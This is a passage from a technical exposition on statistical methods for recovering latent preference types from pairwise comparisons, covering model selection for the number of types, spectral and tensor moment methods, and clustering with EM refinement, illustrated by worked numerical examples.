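The separate types ought to be easy, but the rank methods do badly on them, probably because many cells of the table are empty. Comparison data can also have many empty cells if people's preferences are strong.

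The threshold rule almost never overcounts, but it is conservative because its bound has to cover the error in the whole table. In the example with the 5% type, that error is typically about 0.013 with 5,000 people, but noise alone produces a third singular value of only 0.0044. The rule would therefore probably miss the type that a rank test finds.

The methods can disagree widely on real data. For a British dataset of 3,497 fathers' and sons' occupations in eight categories, Kasahara and Shimotsu's procedures gave five to eight types, and Kwon and Mbakop's gave four or five, depending on δ.

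Other rules use a matrix of answers with one row per person and one column per question. Its expected value has rank r, the number of types, if the types' answer probabilities are linearly independent. Lyu and Gu (2025), in *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery*, estimate r by counting the singular values above 2.01(√ℓ + √m), where m is the number of people and ℓ the number of questions that everyone answers. They prove that this estimate is correct with probability approaching one as m and ℓ grow, if the types are common and distinct enough.

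This rule does not work for short questionnaires. With 500 people and four yes-or-no questions, the threshold is 49, but the answer matrix cannot have a singular value above 44.7, so the rule finds no types. With 5,000 people, suppose 5% have preferences opposite to everyone else's, with win probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The rule needs about 550 questions per person to detect them.

Qing (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data*, chooses the number of types by testing the residuals. The analyst fits a model with a candidate number of types, then divides each residual by its estimated standard deviation and by √m. If the number is right, the largest singular value of the resulting matrix should be at most about 1 + √(ℓ/m). If the singular value is clearly larger, the analyst adds a type and repeats the test.

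Qing proves that this procedure finds the true number of types in large samples and reports that it clearly outperformed an existing method in simulations. The proof requires that no type be rare, that any two types differ on a fixed fraction of the questions, and that the clustering step assign every person to the correct type. Qing's clustering algorithm is not known to assign everyone correctly, and no algorithm could do so with three to five noisy judgments per person.

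Nguyen and Zhang (2023) also use a threshold, in the spectral clustering step of *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*. (The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to full rankings.) They turn each of m rankings of n items into a row with a 0 or 1 for each pair of items, and keep the singular vectors of the resulting matrix up to the last gap between successive singular values that is at least √n · √(m + n) · √(ln n). The analyst supplies the number of types, r, in advance, and the rule only decides how many dimensions, up to r, the clustering uses.

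### Information criteria

AIC and BIC compare fitted models. AIC favors an extra type if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the number of parameters it adds. BIC multiplies this threshold by (ln m)/2. An extra Bradley–Terry type adds n parameters, for its n − 1 scores and its share. A type with unrestricted win probabilities on ℓ questions adds ℓ + 1.

In the example with the 5% type, the best two-type model predicts people's answers almost as well as the true three-type model, with an expected log-likelihood only 0.0028 lower per person. For 5,000 people, this difference adds up to 14, and the three-type model gains roughly 2 more by fitting noise. AIC requires a gain of 5 to add the third type, so it will almost always choose three types. BIC requires 21, so it will usually choose two, and it tends to choose three only with more than 7,000 people. With 500 people, the total gain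 is about 3, and both criteria will usually choose two types.

The usual theory for comparing models does not cover choosing the number of types. If the extra type does not exist, the model can give it a share of zero and any scores, or the same scores as another type and any share, so the likelihood-ratio statistic need not follow its textbook distribution. Qing notes that BIC's convergence to the true number of types depends on conditions that may fail in models with latent variables, and that there is little theory for studies where the number of questions grows with the number of people.

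AIC can choose too many types even when the fitted models use the correct distributions. In Kasahara and Shimotsu's simulation of three types with four normally distributed answers per person, for example, AIC substantially overestimated the number of types. Both criteria also require the highest likelihood for each number of types r, but the EM algorithm can stop at a local maximum, so each r needs several random starts.

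### Holding out whole people

Another approach is to ask which number of types best predicts the answers of new people:

1. Split the people into, say, five groups, keeping all of a person's judgments together.
2. Fit models with one, two, three or more types to four of the groups.
3. For each person in the fifth group, calculate the probability of all their answers together. This is the sum over types of q_k times the product of type k's probabilities for those answers. Add up the logarithms.
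4. Repeat with each group held out in turn, and choose the number of types with the highest total.

Scoring the judgments one at a time would miss the correlations between a person's answers, which are needed to identify the types. In the earlier example with rankings of four items, a single indifferent type and the true model with two types both give each answer to (a,b) or (c,d) a probability of 1/2. But for a person's two answers together, the single type gives 1/4 and the true model gives 1/2. Each person's judgments should also be kept together, either all in the training data or all in the test data. Otherwise, a model could score better by including a type that captures the habits of a few people in the sample but does not recur among new people.

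Held-out likelihood measures how well a model predicts, and the model that predicts best may have fewer types than the population. In the example with the 5% type, a study of 500 people leaves 400 for training each model. Estimating the third type adds an error of about 0.005 per person, which is more than the 0.0028 gained by including it, so two types predict better. With 5,000 people, the added error is only 0.0005, and three types predict better.

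Nguyen and Zhang set aside 20% of the rankings for a final test and 20% of the rest for validation. They choose the number of types by BIC on the validation rankings and report the log-likelihood on the test rankings. Overfitting already lowers the held-out likelihood, so using BIC there penalizes complexity twice and tends to select too few types.

### Too few types or too many

Leaving out a small type may barely affect the estimates for the others. In the example, the best two-type model gives the first camp win probabilities of about 0.805 on questions 1 and 3 and 0.775 on questions 2 and 4, when all four are actually 0.8. But the analyst learns nothing about the missing 5% and will assign its members to a camp they disagree with on half the questions. Leaving out a large type is worse, because merging two opposite camps into one type hides their disagreement and breaks conditional independence.

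With too many types, the data cannot determine the types' shares, because any type can be split into two identical copies in any proportion without changing the fit. In a finite sample, the copies differ because they fit noise, and the analyst may mistake them for real groups. Methods based on moments have a further problem because they divide by the singular values they keep, so keeping a value of 0.0044 that is pure noise multiplies other errors by more than 200.

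None of these methods guards against the false types that dependent answers produce, and a larger sample only makes those types look more certain.

Kwon and Mbakop suggest choosing δ according to whether overcounting or undercounting types would be worse, with a small δ if overcounting is the main concern. The analyst should also not fit more types than the number of judgments per person can identify, even if the criteria support more. A type that narrowly passes the tests can be checked by fitting the model separately to two random halves of the people and seeing whether the type appears in both.

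## Estimating the types with second and third moments

The identifiability results establish when three answers per person determine the types. Sewoong Oh and Devavrat Shah gave a method for computing the types from data in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data*. The first phase uses the tables of second and third moments to find each type's share and its average answer to every pair. The second phase turns those averages into item scores for each type. The analyst supplies the number of types, r, and each person answers ℓ pairs (at least three) drawn at random from the N pairs in use.

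A small example with exact moments shows what each step does. Type 1 makes up 60% of the population and gives the items a, b, c and d the scores 4, 2, 1 and 1. Type 2 makes up the other 40%, with scores 1, 1, 2 and 4. All six pairs are in use, and each person answers three of them. The types' average answers are:

| Pair | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (a,b) | 1/3 | 0 |
| (a,c) | 3/5 | −1/3 |
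| (a,d) | 3/5 | −3/5 |
| (b,c) | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| (b,d) | 1/3 | −3/5 |
| (c,d) | 0 | −1/3 |

The method has to recover this table, and the shares, from moments alone.

### Coding the answers and scaling the moments

For each person, the program stores a number x_e for each of the N pairs e. This number is +1 or −1 as before, or 0 if the person did not answer e.

The product x_e x_f is zero unless the person answered both pairs. Its average over everyone therefore equals the second moment times the probability that a person's draw includes both e and f, which is

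ℓ(ℓ − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

For three given pairs, the probability is

ℓ(ℓ − 1)(ℓ − 2) / (N(N − 1)(N − 2)).

The program divides the averages by these probabilities, which are 1/5 and 1/20 in the example. The results are the entries of two tables, M2 and M3:

M2[e,f] = Σ_k q_k P_ke P_kf and M3[e,f,g] = Σ_k q_k P_ke P_kf P_kg.

For instance, M3 has the entry 0.6 × 1/3 × 3/5 × 3/5 = 0.072 for (a,b), (a,c) and (a,d).

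The main text of *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* uses (ℓ/N)² for two pairs, while its appendix uses the exact factors. The difference is large when people give few judgments. In the example, dividing by (ℓ/N)² = 1/4 and (ℓ/N)³ = 1/8 makes the second moments 0.8 times and the third moments 0.4 times their true size. The method then returns shares of 1.92 and 1.28, and average answers half as large as they should be. These values fit the wrongly scaled tables perfectly, because 1.92 × 0.5² = 0.8 × 0.6 and 1.92 × 0.5³ = 0.4 × 0.6. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) describes the general problem: if the weights in the two tables may differ, one can multiply a component by any constant and adjust its weights to compensate. The only sign of the error here is that the shares add up to 3.2. Using more pairs does not help. With three judgments per person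 and a very large N, the shares are six times too large and the average answers are a third of their true size.

The program can also average x_e x_f over only the people who answered both pairs, and likewise for three pairs. This needs no scaling factor and still works if some pairs came up more often than others.

### Filling in the diagonal of the second-moment table

M2 for the example is below. The entries in parentheses are the ones that the data do not provide.

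| | (a,b) | (a,c) | (a,d) | (b,c) | (b,d) | (c,d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a,b) | (0.067) | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0 |
| (a,c) | 0.120 | (0.260) | 0.296 | 0.164 | 0.200 | 0.044 |
| (a,d) | 0.120 | 0.296 | (0.360) | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.080 |
| (b,c) | 0.067 | 0.164 | 0.200 | (0.111) | 0.147 | 0.044 |
| (b,d) | 0.067 | 0.200 | 0.264 | 0.147 | (0.211) | 0.080 |
| (c,d) | 0 | 0.044 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.080 | (0.044) |

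A diagonal entry is the average, across types, of the square of each type's average answer to a question, but squaring one person's answer always gives 1. After rescaling, every diagonal entry computed from the data would be (N − 1)/(ℓ − 1) = 2.5, whatever people prefer, and this would swamp the real entries. Asking people the same question twice would measure the diagonal directly, but only if they didn't rely on their first answer when giving the second.

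The rank of the table supplies the missing entries. With two types, M2 has rank 2, so every 3×3 block has determinant zero. To find the entry for (a,b), call it z and take the rows (a,b), (a,c) and (b,d) and the columns (a,b), (a,d) and (c,d). This block contains no other diagonal entry:

| | (a,b) | (a,d) | (c,d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a,b) | z | 0.120 | 0 |
| (a,c) | 0.120 | 0.296 | 0.0444 |
| (b,d) | 0.0667 | 0.264 | 0.080 |

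Setting the determinant to zero gives 0.01195z = 0.000796, so z = 0.0667, which is the correct value, 0.6 × (1/3)². The same calculation for r types needs 2r + 1 pairs, because it combines pair e with two separate sets of r other pairs.

Sampling noise makes different blocks give different answers, so the algorithm fits all the known entries at once. It uses a procedure from Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, which they call alternating minimization:

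1. Set the diagonal to zero and put the r leading eigenvectors of the table in the columns of an N × r matrix V.
2. For each pair e, find the r numbers u_e that minimize the sum over f ≠ e of (M2[e,f] − u_e·v_f)², where v_f is row f of V. This is an ordinary regression with N − 1 observations and r coefficients.
3. Collect the rows u_e in a matrix U. Replace V with an orthonormal basis for the columns of U and return to step 2.
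4. When the product of the newest U and the V that produced it stops changing, take that product as the completed table. Average it with its transpose, since M2 is symmetric.

In the example, once the estimate is close to the truth, each pass removes about a third of the remaining error. Jain and Oh's proof that the procedure converges from the starting point in step 1 requires far more than six pairs. With only six, it is safer to add several random starting points and keep the fit with the smallest error.

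A low rank does not always determine the diagonal. Jain and Oh give the example of a table whose only nonzero entry is on the diagonal, so every entry the analyst can see is zero. This would happen if all types were indifferent on every pair except the same one. Their guarantee therefore assumes that the patterns in the table are spread over many pairs, a condition they call incoherence.

### Whitening

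Many sets of types still fit the completed table, because second moments determine the types only up to a rotation. Whitening transforms the problem so that only the rotation is unknown.

The program computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of M2 and keeps the r largest eigenvalues, in a diagonal matrix D, and their eigenvectors, in the columns of U. It then forms two N × r matrices:

W = U D^(−1/2) and B = U D^(1/2).

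The matrix W satisfies WᵀM2W = I, where I is the identity matrix. Let P_k be the column of type k's average answers, and let v_k = √q_k WᵀP_k. Since M2 is the sum of the matrices q_k P_k P_kᵀ, the matrices v_k v_kᵀ sum to I, so v_1, …, v_r are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. Each type corresponds to one axis of an r-dimensional space, and the remaining task is to find the directions of these axes.

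In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.966 and 0.0871. The rows of B are:

| Pair | First column of B | Second column of B |
|---|---|---|
| (a,b) | 0.203 | 0.159 |
| (a,c) | 0.496 | 0.121 |
| (a,d) | 0.600 | −0.012 |
| (b,c) | 0.333 | −0.007 |
| (b,d) | 0.437 | −0.140 |
| (c,d) | 0.130 | −0.166 |

Software may flip the sign of either column, which does not affect the result.

In a small sample, one of the r eigenvalues can be negative and so have no real square root. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* suggests using its absolute value. But type shares cannot be negative, so here a negative eigenvalue more likely means that the sample is too small for r types or that r is too large.

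### Whitening the third moments

The analyst now applies W to M3 along all three of its dimensions, which produces an r × r × r tensor with entries

H[a,b,c] = Σ_{e,f,g} M3[e,f,g] W_ea W_fb W_gc,

where a, b and c now run from 1 to r. Because WᵀP_k = v_k/√q_k, this tensor equals

H[a,b,c] = Σ_k (1/√q_k) v_ka v_kb v_kc.

The third moments are also incomplete. Any entry in which a pair appears twice is missing, which is 96 of the 216 entries in the example. The algorithm does not fill them in. Instead, it looks for the tensor H that best explains the entries that it does have:

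1. For each person, add up x_e x_f x_g W_ea W_fb W_gc over all ordered triples of different pairs that they answered. Average over people and apply the scaling factor for third moments. The result is an r × r × r tensor, R.
2. For any candidate H, the model predicts M3[e,f,g] = Σ_{a,b,c} H[a,b,c] B_ea B_fb B_gc. Compute these predictions, set those with a repeated pair to zero, and apply W along all three dimensions. This gives a second r × r × r tensor, which depends linearly on H.
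3. Find the H for which the second tensor is closest to R. This is a least-squares problem with r³ equations and r³ unknowns.

Both tensors leave out the same entries, so the omission does not bias H. In the example, the solution is H[1,1,1] = 0.259, H[1,1,2] = 0.967, H[1,2,2] = −0.218 and H[2,2,2] = 1.074. The other four entries equal H[1,1,2] or H[1,2,2] because the order of the indices does not matter.

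The program does not need to store M3. Fang and colleagues note that machine-learning applications can involve hundreds of thousands of items. With 100,000 items, M3 would have about 10^15 entries even for the smallest connected set of pairs, while H has 27 entries when there are three types. A person with three judgments contributes only six terms to each entry of R.

To simplify the proofs, the algorithm estimates M2 from half of the people and M3 from the other half. In practice, an analyst might prefer to use everyone for both, but the theorem does not cover this.

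Whitening can greatly magnify noise. It divides by the square root of an eigenvalue along each of the third-moment table's three dimensions, so errors in the direction of the weaker pattern grow by a factor of 0.0871^(−3/2), or about 39. With 5,000 people giving three judgments each, the estimate of H[2,2,2] has a standard error of more than 3 even if W is exact, compared with a true value of 1.074. The errors grow this much because the two types in the example are nearly opposite, which leaves the second-moment table with one strong pattern and one weak one. A small change to the coding, described below, mostly removes this problem.

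### The tensor power method

For a vector u of length 1, let H(u) be the vector whose a-th entry is Σ_{b,c} H[a,b,c] u_b u_c. The axes v_k are eigenvectors of H, meaning that H(v_k) = λ_k v_k, with eigenvalue λ_k = 1/√q_k. *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) finds these eigenvectors by starting from some u and repeatedly replacing it with H(u) scaled to length 1.

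To see why this works, write u as a combination of the axes, with coefficients c_1, …, c_r. One pass turns each c_k into λ_k c_k², before rescaling. The numbers λ_k c_k are therefore squared in every pass, and the largest in absolute value soon dwarfs the others. Starting from u = (0, 1) in the example, the passes give

(−0.199, 0.980), (−0.446, 0.895), (−0.589, 0.808), (−0.616, 0.788), (−0.617, 0.787),

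and the vector then stays the same. Its eigenvalue, Σ H[a,b,c] u_a u_b u_c, is 1.581. Starting from (1, 0), the method instead finds (0.787, 0.617), with eigenvalue 1.291.

The power method for matrices almost always converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, but the tensor power method can converge to any of the types, depending on where it starts. It can also recover types of equal size. If a matrix has two equal eigenvalues, any mix of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, so the matrix is not enough to identify the types. A tensor has some extra eigenvectors too, but they are unstable, so the method converges to one of the v_k from almost any starting point.

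In real data, H contains errors and may have no exact set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Anandkumar and colleagues make the method robust as follows:

1. Run the passes from many random starting points.
2. Keep the endpoint u with the largest value of Σ H[a,b,c] u_a u_b u_c, run some more passes from there, and record the resulting vector v and eigenvalue λ.
3. Subtract λ v_a v_b v_c from every H[a,b,c] and go back to step 1 until there are r vectors.

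They prove that if the errors in H have size at most ε, and ε is small enough, each eigenvalue is within 5ε of the truth and each vector within 8ε/λ. This is not obvious, because each subtraction uses an imperfect estimate, and a simple argument would give errors that accumulate.

Each type's share follows from its eigenvalue as q_k = 1/λ_k², which gives 1/1.291² = 0.6 for type 1 and 1/1.581² = 0.4 for type 2. Each type's average answers are P_k = λ_k B v_k. For type 2 and the pair (c,d), this gives 1.581 × (−0.617 × 0.130 − 0.787 × 0.166) = −0.333, as in the first table.

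The shares are sensitive to errors in the eigenvalues. If the method returned 1.191 or 1.391 instead of 1.291, the estimated share would be 70% or 52% instead of 60%. The estimated shares may not add up to one, and the estimated average answers may fall outside the range from −1 to 1. Jain and Oh raise any share or probability below a small threshold to that threshold, then rescale so that the total is one. The algorithm for comparisons cuts average answers off at −1 and 1.

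### From average answers to item scores

Any one pair gives the ratio between two scores, since the odds of i over j are (1 + P)/(1 − P), where P is the average answer to the pair (i,j). But the estimated ratios contradict each other when the pairs form cycles. The algorithm combines them with the method of *Rank Centrality* (2012), which treats the items as stops on a random walk:

1. Let d be the largest number of pairs in use that contain the same item.
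2. From item i, move to item j with probability 1/d times the type's estimated probability of picking j over i. If i is the first-named item of the pair, that probability is (1 − P)/2. For the move from j to i, use (1 + P)/2.
3. With the remaining probability, stay put.
4. Repeat until the share of time spent at each item settles. These shares are the scores, up to a common factor.

(The formulas in *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* have the opposite signs because +1 there means that the second-named item won.)

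For type 1, d = 3. A walker at a moves to b with probability 11.1%, to c with 6.7% and to d with 6.7%, and otherwise stays. In the long run, the walker spends 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the time at a, b, c and d, a ratio of 4 : 2 : 1 : 1. This holds because, when the time spent at i is proportional to w_i, the walker goes from i to j as often as from j to i, since both flows are proportional to w_i w_j/(w_i + w_j).

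Suppose the first phase makes one error, estimating type 1's average for (a,d) as 0.5 instead of 0.6. From that pair alone, the odds of a over d would be 3 instead of 4, but the random walk gives 3.4 because the other five pairs move the estimate back toward 4. *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-$K$ Ranking* (2017) shows that Rank Centrality is as good as possible, in a precise sense, at finding the best K items when a single type answers. Here the inputs come from the tensor method and their errors are related, so Oh and Shah had to extend the original analysis, which assumed independent comparisons.

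The pairs in use must form a connected graph. The walk can also break down if the first phase estimates that a type never picks any item of one group over any item of another. The walk then leaves the losing group permanently, and every item in that group scores zero. A reviewer of *Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* raised this problem, which L. R. Ford Jr. had described in 1957. The authors replied that it is very unlikely under the conditions of their theorem. In a small study, limiting the average answers to between −0.99 and 0.99, for example, prevents it.

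### Exactly opposite types

The method requires M2 to have rank r. Suppose type 1 has the scores 8, 4, 2 and 1, and type 2 has 1, 2, 4 and 8. Type 1's average answers are 1/3, 3/5, 7/9, 1/3, 3/5 and 1/3, and type 2's are the same with the signs reversed. The product of any two average answers is therefore the same for both types, so M2 has rank one whatever the types' shares are. Its second eigenvalue is zero, so whitening would require dividing by zero.

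With real data, the program may not stop, because sampling noise makes the second eigenvalue slightly different from zero. The method will then usually return two types made largely of magnified noise. With r = 1 and shares of 0.6 and 0.4, the only eigenvalue is 0.2, which implies an impossible share of 1/0.2² = 25, and the estimated average answers are those of the whole population.

Three judgments per person still identify these types if the analyst also uses the first moments, which M2 and M3 leave out. To include them, give every person an additional entry, x_0 = 1. Type k's list of average answers now begins with a 1, and the lists (1, P_1) and (1, −P_1) are linearly independent. The tables change as follows:

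- M2 gets a new row and column, which hold the first moments (the averages of x_e, divided by ℓ/N) and a 1 in the corner.
- In M3, an entry with one index equal to 0 is a second moment, one with two such indices is a first moment, and M3[0,0,0] is 1.
- Only entries that repeat one of the N real pairs are missing.

The rest of the algorithm stays the same, as long as steps 1 and 2 for the third moments treat the entry for x_0 as known even when it appears more than once. In the example with opposite types, the eigenvalues of M2 are now 1.747 and 0.911, and the whitened tensor again has the eigenvalues 1.291 and 1.581. The repair also works if the two types are equally common. The new entry also sets the scale, because each recovered list should begin with 1. If one doesn't, the scaling factors are probably wrong or the sample is too small.

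The constant entry is worth adding even when the types are not exactly opposite. In the first example, it raises the smaller eigenvalue of M2 from 0.087 to 0.812, so whitening multiplies errors in the third moments by at most 1.4 instead of 39.

The failure comes from coding answers as +1 and −1. Jain and Oh instead use a separate 0-or-1 indicator for each possible answer. The indicators for one question add up to one, so their coding already contains a constant. They discuss a crowdsourcing model with two equally common kinds of question, whose true answers are opposite. Each worker is right with the same probability on both kinds, so the two lists of answer probabilities are mirror images. M2 still has a second nonzero singular value as long as the workers do better or worse than chance.

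The constant does not help with three types on a line, because their lists remain linearly dependent. Anandkumar and colleagues point out that combining several observations into one, like the composite answers described earlier, can often restore independence. The coordinates would then be products of two answers. The analyst would need two such products and one further answer from each person, for a total of five judgments, the number that identifiability requires.

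### Related methods and the evidence so far

Whitening and tensor decomposition are also used outside the study of preferences. Anandkumar and colleagues use the same steps for topic models, where a document corresponds to a person, its topic to the type, and its words to the judgments. These models have no missing diagonal, because a word can appear twice in a document. *Finite Sample Analysis of Tensor Decomposition for Learning Mixtures of Linear Systems* (2024) also whitens a third-order tensor, applies the power method and converts the results back to the original coordinates. An older alternative, credited to R. Jennrich, compares slices of the tensor with each other, as in the eigenvalue example for two types and three answers.

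Jain and Oh solved the problem of the missing entries for data in which everyone answers every question. Oh and Shah extended their result to people who each answer only a few pairs. Jain and Oh note that an algorithm published in 2008 by Feldman, O'Donnell and Servedio works for every mixture, with no condition on the second moments, but the exponent in its running time grows with r³, and r³ is 27 for three types. The spectral method runs in polynomial time but can fail if the eigenvalues of M2 are very unequal. Jain and Oh suspect this is a weakness of spectral methods in general, since the problem itself is not necessarily harder in such cases. The opposite types, for example, become easy with one additional entry.

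*Identification of Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions* (Gordon, Jahn and colleagues, 2023) addresses the general problem, assuming that the types are separated by some amount ζ and that each person answers at least 2r − 1 questions. The number of people required and the running time both grow like 1/ζ raised to a multiple of r, while the best earlier bound on the number of people had r² log r in the exponent. The method also relies on tensor decomposition.

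The generalized method of moments can also estimate the item scores directly. It writes a chosen set of observable frequencies as functions of the scores and shares, then searches for the values that bring the predicted frequencies closest to the observed ones. It needs no whitening and uses the Bradley–Terry formula from the start, but it requires nonlinear optimization. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, developed such an estimator for two types and rankings of several items. In their experiments, it was much faster than an existing EM-type algorithm and about as accurate with the same amount of data. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) extends it to partial rankings, such as each person's top three items, or their top two together with separate pairwise comparisons.

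That work also states that two types are identifiable from choices among sets of two, three and four items, even if the data don't show which choices came from the same person. *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Tang, 2020) still treats the four-item case as a conjecture and proves only that exceptions have measure zero. Tang's algorithm for such unlinked choices assumes that the shares of the two types are known. He explains that moment methods do not apply to these data because the choice frequencies lack the low-rank structure that linked answers from the same person provide.

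*Learning Mixed Multinomial Logit Model from Ordinal Data* reports no experiments, on real or simulated data, for its comparison algorithm. One reviewer noted that tensor methods had been criticized as unstable and asked for numerical tests, and another suggested a well-known dataset of sushi preferences. The authors replied that their contribution was theoretical and that they hoped to validate it extensively on real data next. The factor of 39 in the example suggests that the concern about instability was justified, at least for the original coding.

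Anandkumar and colleagues describe the method of moments as a complement to maximum likelihood. An analyst can start from the moment estimates and take a single step of Newton's method on the likelihood, which often gives an estimator that is quick to compute and as accurate as possible in large samples.

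## Grouping people first and refining with the EM algorithm

Moment methods estimate the types without assigning people to them. The other common approach is to group people with similar answers, fit an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to each group, and then revise the groups and scores together. This avoids third moments and whitening, and it works well if each person gives many answers. If each person gives only a few, many people end up in the wrong group, and recruiting more people doesn't change that.

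### Grouping people by net wins

Two people's answers are hard to compare directly if each has judged only a small fraction of the possible pairs. Suppose there are 100 items and each person judges 50 of the 4,950 pairs, drawn at random. On average, two people then have only half a pair in common, but both have judged about 40 of the same items. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, use this overlap. For each person, they count each item's wins minus its losses and divide by √n, where n is the number of items. The resulting list of n numbers is the person's net-win vector. For example, someone who picks a over b, a over c and d over b has net wins of 2 for a, −2 for b, −1 for c and 1 for d before the division.

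Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the answers at random into two sets, one for grouping people and one for estimating scores. Some answers enter both sets and some enter neither, which makes the choice of pairs in one set independent of the choice in the other.
2. Compute the net-win vectors from the first set and stack them in a table with one row per person. Keep only the r strongest patterns in this table.
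3. Pick a person at random and group them with everyone whose row lies within a fixed distance. Repeat with someone not yet in a group until there are r groups, and put any leftover people in arbitrary groups.
4. Fit a Bradley–Terry model to each group by maximum likelihood, using the second set of answers.

Net wins discard information about which item beat which, but little of it helps tell types apart. If two items' log scores differ by d, the average answer is (e^d − 1)/(e^d + 1), which is close to d/2 when d is small. A type's average answers to all pairs are then nearly a linear function of its n log scores, and net wins preserve this linear part. Even if a type always chooses according to a fixed ranking of many items, the linear part accounts for two thirds of the squared length of its list of average answers. Using net wins also reduces the squared noise by a factor of about n/2,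 which is 50 for 100 items.

Wu and colleagues prove a guarantee for r equally large types with random log scores, where the best item beats the worst at most 99.3% of the time. If the numbers of people and items are similar, each person needs to give about r² judgments, times some powers of logarithms. The algorithm then puts all but a fraction 1/ln m of each type in the right group, where m is the number of people. With 10,000 people, up to 11% may be in the wrong group. The constants are so large that, with two types, 1,000 people and 1,000 items, the theorem taken literally requires each person to judge two thirds of all 499,500 pairs.

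The simulations are more useful for comparing methods. With 1,200 people and 1,200 items, Wu and colleagues looked for the smallest number of judgments per person that kept the share of misgrouped people below 5%. Methods based on net wins needed far fewer judgments than spectral clustering of the raw answers, and keeping only the r strongest patterns reduced the number further. In these simulations, they used k-means instead of the distance rule in step 3. K-means alternates between assigning each row to the nearest group center and moving each center to the average of its rows. Applying k-means to the raw answers never came close to finding the groups.

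They also prove that a few misgrouped people have a limited effect on a group's scores. The relative error in those scores is at most a constant times the larger of the ordinary sampling error and the misgrouped share. Adding people reduces the sampling error but generally not the misgrouped share.

### Grouping people by principal components

In *Learning RUMs*, Shah and Song (2018) group people by their full lists of answers. RUMs are random utility models, which generalize the earlier model of people adding random amounts to the items' log scores. Each answer is coded as 1/2 or −1/2, and a missing answer as 0. The algorithm drops patterns with singular values below a threshold from the table of answers, then links any two people whose resulting rows are close. Each set of linked people is a group, so the analyst does not have to choose the number of types in advance.

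This method makes weaker assumptions than Oh and Shah's moment method. The random amounts need not follow the distribution behind the Bradley–Terry model, and their distribution can differ between types. A person's answers may be dependent, as when they all come from a single ranking, because the analysis treats dependence as noise and bounds its size. The number of types may exceed the rank of the table of average answers. For example, two types with exactly opposite tastes form a table of rank one, but their average answers differ, so the method can still separate them.

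Under Shah and Song's conditions for Bradley–Terry types, everyone lands in the right group with high probability, but each person has to judge a large share of all pairs. With r types and n items, that share must be at least of order √(r/n) · ln n. If we ignore the constants, two types and 100 items require about 65% of the pairs, or 3,200 judgments per person. The two thresholds must also fall in ranges that depend on the unknown types, so in practice the analyst has to tune them.

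In a simulation with 30 items and 100 types, the algorithm succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, partly succeeded at 0.5 and failed at 1, which was also the standard deviation of the utilities. At that level, distances between people of the same type and distances between people of different types no longer formed separate peaks. In another simulation, with two types, the share of people put in the wrong group approached 50%, no better than chance, as the fraction of pairs judged fell towards zero.

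### What misgrouped people do to the estimates

Suppose two equally common types answer several different questions. On every question, the first type picks the first-named item with probability 0.7, and the second type picks it with probability 0.3. An analyst who knows these probabilities does best by assigning each person to the type that matches most of their answers. With three judgments, someone of the first type is misgrouped if they pick the first-named item at most once, which has probability 0.3³ + 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 21.6%.

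The errors also distort the groups' apparent preferences. This table shows how often each group picks the first-named item, assuming an unlimited number of people. The last column shows the same for a population without types, in which everyone picks at random.

| Judgments per person | People in the wrong group | Apparent win rates, true rates 0.7 and 0.3 | Apparent win rates if everyone is indifferent |
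|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 0.79 and 0.21 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| 11 | 8% | 0.71 and 0.29 | 0.62 and 0.38 |
| 21 | 3% | 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.59 and 0.41 |

With three judgments, grouping overstates the disagreement because it uses the same answers to assign people to groups and to estimate each group's preferences. A person of the second type who happens to pick the first-named item twice joins the first group, and those two answers count toward that group's preferences. In the indifferent population, three judgments per person produce two groups that seem to disagree strongly. Even after 21 judgments, the false groups differ by 18 percentage points.

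Using separate answers for grouping and estimation, as Wu and colleagues do, removes this bias but leaves another. If the analyst groups people by three answers and then checks their answers to a fourth question, the first group picks the first-named item with probability 0.784 × 0.7 + 0.216 × 0.3 = 0.61. The groups now seem to disagree less than the types do, because each group contains people of both types. The check is still useful because in the indifferent population it gives 0.5 for both groups, which shows that those groups are not real.

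Errors are larger in practice than in the table because the analyst does not know in advance which answers go together. When crowdsourcing workers label images or documents, a majority vote is a natural first guess at each item's label, and *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) starts from it. Preference types have no such ready-made labels.

### Soft assignment with EM

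The EM algorithm avoids both biases by dividing each person among the types. It starts with some shares q_k and scores for every type, and repeats two steps:

- E-step: for each person u and type k, let L_uk be the probability that a member of type k gives all of u's answers. Set the weight a_uk = q_k L_uk / Σ_j q_j L_uj, which is the probability that u belongs to type k under the current estimates.
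- M-step: set q_k to the average of a_uk over all people. Then choose type k's scores to maximize Σ_u a_uk ln L_uk, which is the ordinary Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with each person's answers weighted by a_uk.

In the example, suppose each type has a single win probability and EM starts from the grouped estimates of 0.79 and 0.21. Its first three passes give 0.739, 0.720 and 0.710 for the first type, and the estimates converge to 0.7. At the true win probabilities, a person who picks the first-named item two times out of three counts 70% towards the first type and 30% towards the second. These are the actual proportions of the two types among such people, so the weighted average reproduces the true win probability.

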